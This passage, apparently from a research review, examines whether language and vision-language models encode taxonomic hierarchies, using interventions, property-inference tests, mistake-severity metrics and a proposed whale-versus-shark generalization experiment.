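|---|---|---|---|
| behavior that respects the hierarchy | given that all mammals have some property, the model applies it to dogs | its answers follow category membership | whether they depend on the taxonomy, on memorized sentences or on mere similarity |
| errors that fall on close relatives | the model labels a Samoyed as another breed | its confusions line up with the taxonomy | whether it confuses breeds because they are related or because they look alike |
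| interventions | researchers replace the "mammal" part of a dog's vector, and the answer changes | that part of the vector can affect the answer | whether it stands for membership or for similarity |

Interventions give the strongest evidence because they change the representation while keeping the question the same. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two kinds, ablation and isolation. Ablation removes a set of directions from the activations, and a large drop in performance suggests that the model needs them. Isolation keeps only those directions, and if the model still performs well, they are enough for the task. Any large change to the activations may disrupt a model, so both methods need a comparison with an equal number of random directions. Retraining the whole network, as with AligNet, is a much less precise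 intervention.

### Nearly the same geometry, different answers

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, by Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), compares seven language models with seven vision-language models that developers built by training them further on images and text. The test uses only text. Qin and colleagues turned lists of the objects in photographs into written descriptions and asked yes-or-no questions about them. They then replaced the object's name in the questions with a broader category. If a description mentions a dog, the question might be whether the scene contains any mammals.

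Each question came with four others about things outside the dog's chain of categories, such as fruit. A model got credit only if it answered all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve 3% of the time. The vision-language model scored higher in six of the seven pairs. It did little better than chance without the descriptions, so it probably hadn't memorized the answers.

To compare the models' hierarchies, Qin and colleagues applied the method of Park and colleagues to each model's unembedding vectors. They computed the cosine similarities between concepts and correlated the results for the two models in each pair. They also gave all the models a second task, in which a broad category has an invented property and the model must decide whether a narrower one has it too. The table shows both results:

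| Language model and its vision-language version | Correlation of their geometries | Second task, language model | Second task, vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.99 | 50% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1, MLlama 3.2 | 0.99 | 50% | 68% |
| the same pair, tuned to follow instructions | 0.99 | 51% | 50% |
| Mistral, LLaVA-Next | 0.99 | 69% | 78% |
| Qwen2, Molmo | 0.96 | 60% | 81% |
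| Qwen2 (instruction-tuned), LLaVA-OneVision | 0.99 | 84% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.95 | 78% | 83% |

Among pairs with a correlation of 0.99, the change in score ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 24. The models also agreed with WordNet about equally well before and after the extra training, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.43. In most pairs, both models did equally well on direct questions such as whether a cat is an animal. We therefore can't tell from the distances between words whether a model will apply its categories in a particular task. The extra training also doesn't improve a model's use of categories on every task. LLaVA-1.5 gained the most on the second task but was the only vision-language model that did worse than its partner on the scene descriptions.

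The two Qwen2.5 models represent the vocabulary in nearly the same way but differ in how they represent whole questions. Qin and colleagues took the final vector for each question and tried to separate the questions that named a true category from the rest. On the study's web page, *Vision and Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge*, they report that the separating line had an error of 0.36 for the vision-language model and 0.52 for the language model.

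They point out that this evidence is correlational, and that the vision-language models also received more text, which could explain some of the improvement. Appearance seems to matter even though the task is in words. Qwen2.5-VL did better on categories whose members look like the category as a whole, but this relation was weaker and not statistically significant for Qwen2.5.

Models can also name an animal correctly but put it in the wrong higher-level group. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, asked four-choice questions about photographs at every level of a taxonomy, using the most similar labels as wrong options. On one large collection of animals, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right species for 64% of photographs, but the right answer at every level for only 43%. It made a higher-level error on about a third of the animals it named correctly. The gap was much larger for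 OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP, which scored 81% and 13% on ImageNet's animals.

Tan and colleagues inspected the activations of open models and found that the language model's vectors contained enough information to recover the hierarchy, even though its answers didn't reflect it. For birds, putting the complete taxonomy in the prompt helped little.

### Category membership against similarity

When a model extends a property from birds to robins, it may be using the fact that robins are birds or only their resemblance to typical birds. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They asked four language models questions of the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because "daxable" is an invented word, the models could not answer by recalling a fact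 about robins.

They used 2,016 pairs of a category and a true member, and another 2,016 pairs of a category and an outsider. Half the outsiders were very similar to the category and half were very dissimilar. They measured similarity in two ways, from the contexts in which words appear and from the human odd-one-out choices in THINGS. By the second measure, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82), so a model that relied on similarity alone would be more likely to extend the property from birds to bees than to penguins.

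The models answered 79% to 90% of the questions correctly. On average they favored "yes" for true members even when similarity was low, and they seldom favored it for non-members that resembled the category. But their confidence in "yes" also rose with similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 for the similarity measure based on THINGS. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because members tend to resemble their category.

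People's answers also vary with similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues cite experiments by Sloman (1998) in which people extended properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, while agreeing that both are birds. So a model whose answers are influenced by similarity may still have a taxonomy.

#### Swapping part of the activation

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activation vector that carries the judgment "B is a kind of A." Suppose the model receives one question about birds and orchids and another about birds and robins. In simplified form, the intervention replaces the first question's activation vector $h_1$ with

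$$h'=R^{\top}\big((1-m)\odot Rh_1+m\odot Rh_2\big)$$

where $h_2$ is the vector from the second question, $R$ is a learned rotation, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $m$ is 1 for the coordinates to be swapped and 0 for the others. If the swapped coordinates carry the judgment, the answer about orchids should change from no to yes. Training chooses the rotation that makes such swaps work best, and the test uses new questions.

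The swaps worked best around the last token of the second noun, in the middle layers. As a control, the researchers trained the same method to produce two irrelevant words instead of "yes" and "no," and it always did worse. The table gives the best results with similarity based on THINGS. In the last column, all the members were dissimilar to their category and all the outsiders were similar to it:

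| Model | Its own correct answers | Successful swaps, all pairs | Successful swaps, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are fundamentally entangled in these models. The drop in the last column supports this, but it was only 3 to 5 points when similarity was measured from word contexts. The swaps also succeeded about as often as the models' own answers were right, so they may simply have transferred each model's judgment, including its usual mistakes. That would confirm that similarity affects the judgment, but it would not rule out a separate signal for membership earlier in the network.

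#### Readable but hardly used

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata and colleagues measured, for each category, how often they could read an item's parent category from its vector and how often they could change the model's answer by subtracting the direction for one parent and adding the direction for another. For organisms, Llama 3.2 3B scored 90% on reading and 65% on changing. Qwen3 14B scored 80% and 12%, so its vectors contained the hierarchy, but changing the directions rarely changed its answers. Perhaps the model relies on other directions that the method missed.

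Where the edits worked, their success depended on the direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, they succeeded 56% of the time on average, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. Some edits also affected higher levels of the hierarchy. After Sakata and colleagues used an edit to move the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model favored Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia.

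When an edit to a place should have changed all three levels, it changed the country 30% of the time, the region 56% and the continent 63%. The region and continent changed more often than the country, which was the level the researchers had edited, so the model probably didn't derive them from the country. The direction for Morocco, for example, may simply include "Africa."

### How severe a classifier's mistakes are

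Researchers who study image classifiers more often look at errors. The usual measure is mistake severity, the average number of levels one must climb from the correct class to reach a group that also contains the wrong answer:

$$\text{severity}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E}\Big(\text{depth}(y_i)-\text{depth}\big(\text{lca}(y_i,\hat y_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here $E$ is the set of mistakes, $y_i$ is the correct class, $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer, and $\text{lca}$ is the narrowest group containing both classes. In an example from *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), naming the wrong family of frogs scores 1 and naming a mouse scores 3.

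A low score of this kind can come from visual resemblance alone, though *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) treats it as a sign that a model has a better semantic understanding of WordNet's classes. Labeling a Samoyed as a Pomeranian scores 1 because WordNet lists both as spitzes. But spitzes also share pointed ears, thick fur and a curled tail, so a classifier that compared only ears and fur would make the same mistake. If wrong answers for dogs were random, only 12% would be other dogs, so a much higher share rules out chance but not visual resemblance.

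A model can also have a hierarchy and still confuse animals from distant branches of it. Similarly, a person who knows that whales are mammals may mistake a distant fin for a shark's. Mistakes depend on what the picture shows as well as on how the model organizes its categories.

Severity isn't always low, even for accurate models. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) reports results for Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, using a tree of height 4. Across five sets of prompts, CLIP classified 88% to 91% of the photographs correctly, and its mistakes had an average severity between 2.45 and 2.65. The average severity was thus more than half the tree's height, possibly because unrelated dishes can look alike on a plate.

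The average severity is also easy to lower by adding mild mistakes. Suppose a classifier makes 10 mistakes in 100 photographs, all with severity 3. If it then makes 20 more with severity 1, its average falls from 3 to 1.67, though it has corrected nothing. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) warned of a delicate balance between accuracy and severity. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that existing methods had lowered the average largely by adding mild mistakes. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) describes several methods that had lower averages than its own method but made many more mistakes at every level of severity. Counts at each level are therefore more informative than the average.

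A network's errors may also be weak evidence of how it arranges its classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) sorted the errors of over 900 models into types and found that a model's accuracy strongly predicted the share of each type, regardless of architecture or training data. Yet label smoothing can considerably change the distances between classes without changing accuracy.

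### Teaching a new property of whales

A better test would teach a model something new about whales and check whether the model also applies it to dogs, which are also mammals, or to sharks, which look more like whales and live in the same water. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) describe the closest experiment to this in *Latent Taxonomies*. They invented eight things with nonsense names, arranged them in a tree that split in two at each level, and gave each group its own shared properties. They mixed sentences stating these properties into the ordinary training text of existing language models.

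When the models learned a new property of one item, the probability of that property rose more for the item's closest relative than for distant ones. This difference disappeared if the training text left out the shared properties. Clustering the vectors of OLMo 2 1B recovered the whole tree after this training but not before. The same data thus produced both the tree structure in the vectors and the stronger generalization to close relatives. But the closest relatives also shared the most properties, so the experiment couldn't separate category from similarity, as a test with whales can, because whales are mammals that resemble fish.

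The test could use an invented property $P$, such as having a certain hormone, and sentences attributing it to orcas and grey whales. (The bare word "whale" is risky because a whale shark is a fish.) The score compares how much the property's probability rises for dogs and for sharks:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(P\mid\text{dog})}{p_{\text{before}}(P\mid\text{dog})}-\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(P\mid\text{shark})}{p_{\text{before}}(P\mid\text{shark})}$$

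These are three possible outcomes, with made-up probabilities:

| Outcome | Dog, before and after | Shark, before and after | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| spreads mainly to dogs | 0.002, 0.016 | 0.001, 0.002 | 1.39 |
| spreads mainly to sharks | 0.002, 0.004 | 0.001, 0.008 | −1.39 |
| spreads equally | 0.002, 0.008 | 0.001, 0.004 | 0 |

In the last row, the property is twice as likely for dogs as for sharks at the end, but that was already true before the model learned anything about whales. Without the earlier measurement, the final ratio would look like evidence of a hierarchy.

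One positive score could reflect something peculiar to dogs, so the test should include other mammals and other fish. It should also run in reverse, starting with a property of sharks that the model could extend to trout or to whales. The kind of property also matters. Rodriguez and colleagues note that bears and whales probably share biological properties because both are mammals, while behavioral properties may follow other groupings. If whales have a hormone, a model that uses the taxonomy sensibly should extend it to dogs, but if whales catch a parasite from seawater, the model should extend it to sharks. A model that relies on one fixed set of distances would tend to extend both properties to the same animals.

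Researchers could then compare the results with the model's distances. A conflict is quite possible, since Sakata and colleagues read the correct narrow group, cetaceans, from the vector for "dolphin" in Llama 3.1 8B, but then read "fish" instead of "mammal." If orcas lay closer to sharks than to dogs and the model still attributed the orca's hormone to dogs, those distances wouldn't explain the inference. Researchers could also replace the "mammal" direction in the orca's vector with the "fish" direction and check whether the model now attributes the hormone to sharks, using random directions as the control.

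If the property spread to neither animal, the result would be inconclusive. Sobotka and colleagues found less spreading in larger models when the amount of new text was fixed, perhaps because larger models memorize individual facts faster. A large model could have a good taxonomy and still store the sentence about orcas as an isolated fact.

The test is harder to run with pictures. If an image classifier were kept fixed and given an extra output trained on whale photographs, that output would respond to anything with similar features, so the results would largely repeat the distances between those features. Vision-language models are better candidates, though appearance can affect them too. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, connected an image encoder to a language model without changing either, and found that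 the language model's knowledge of broader categories carried over to pictures. This still happened when they deliberately mismatched pictures and labels, but only if the pictures within each category looked alike. Whales and dogs don't look alike, so a property learned from pictures of whales might not extend to dogs, even if the same model would extend it in text.
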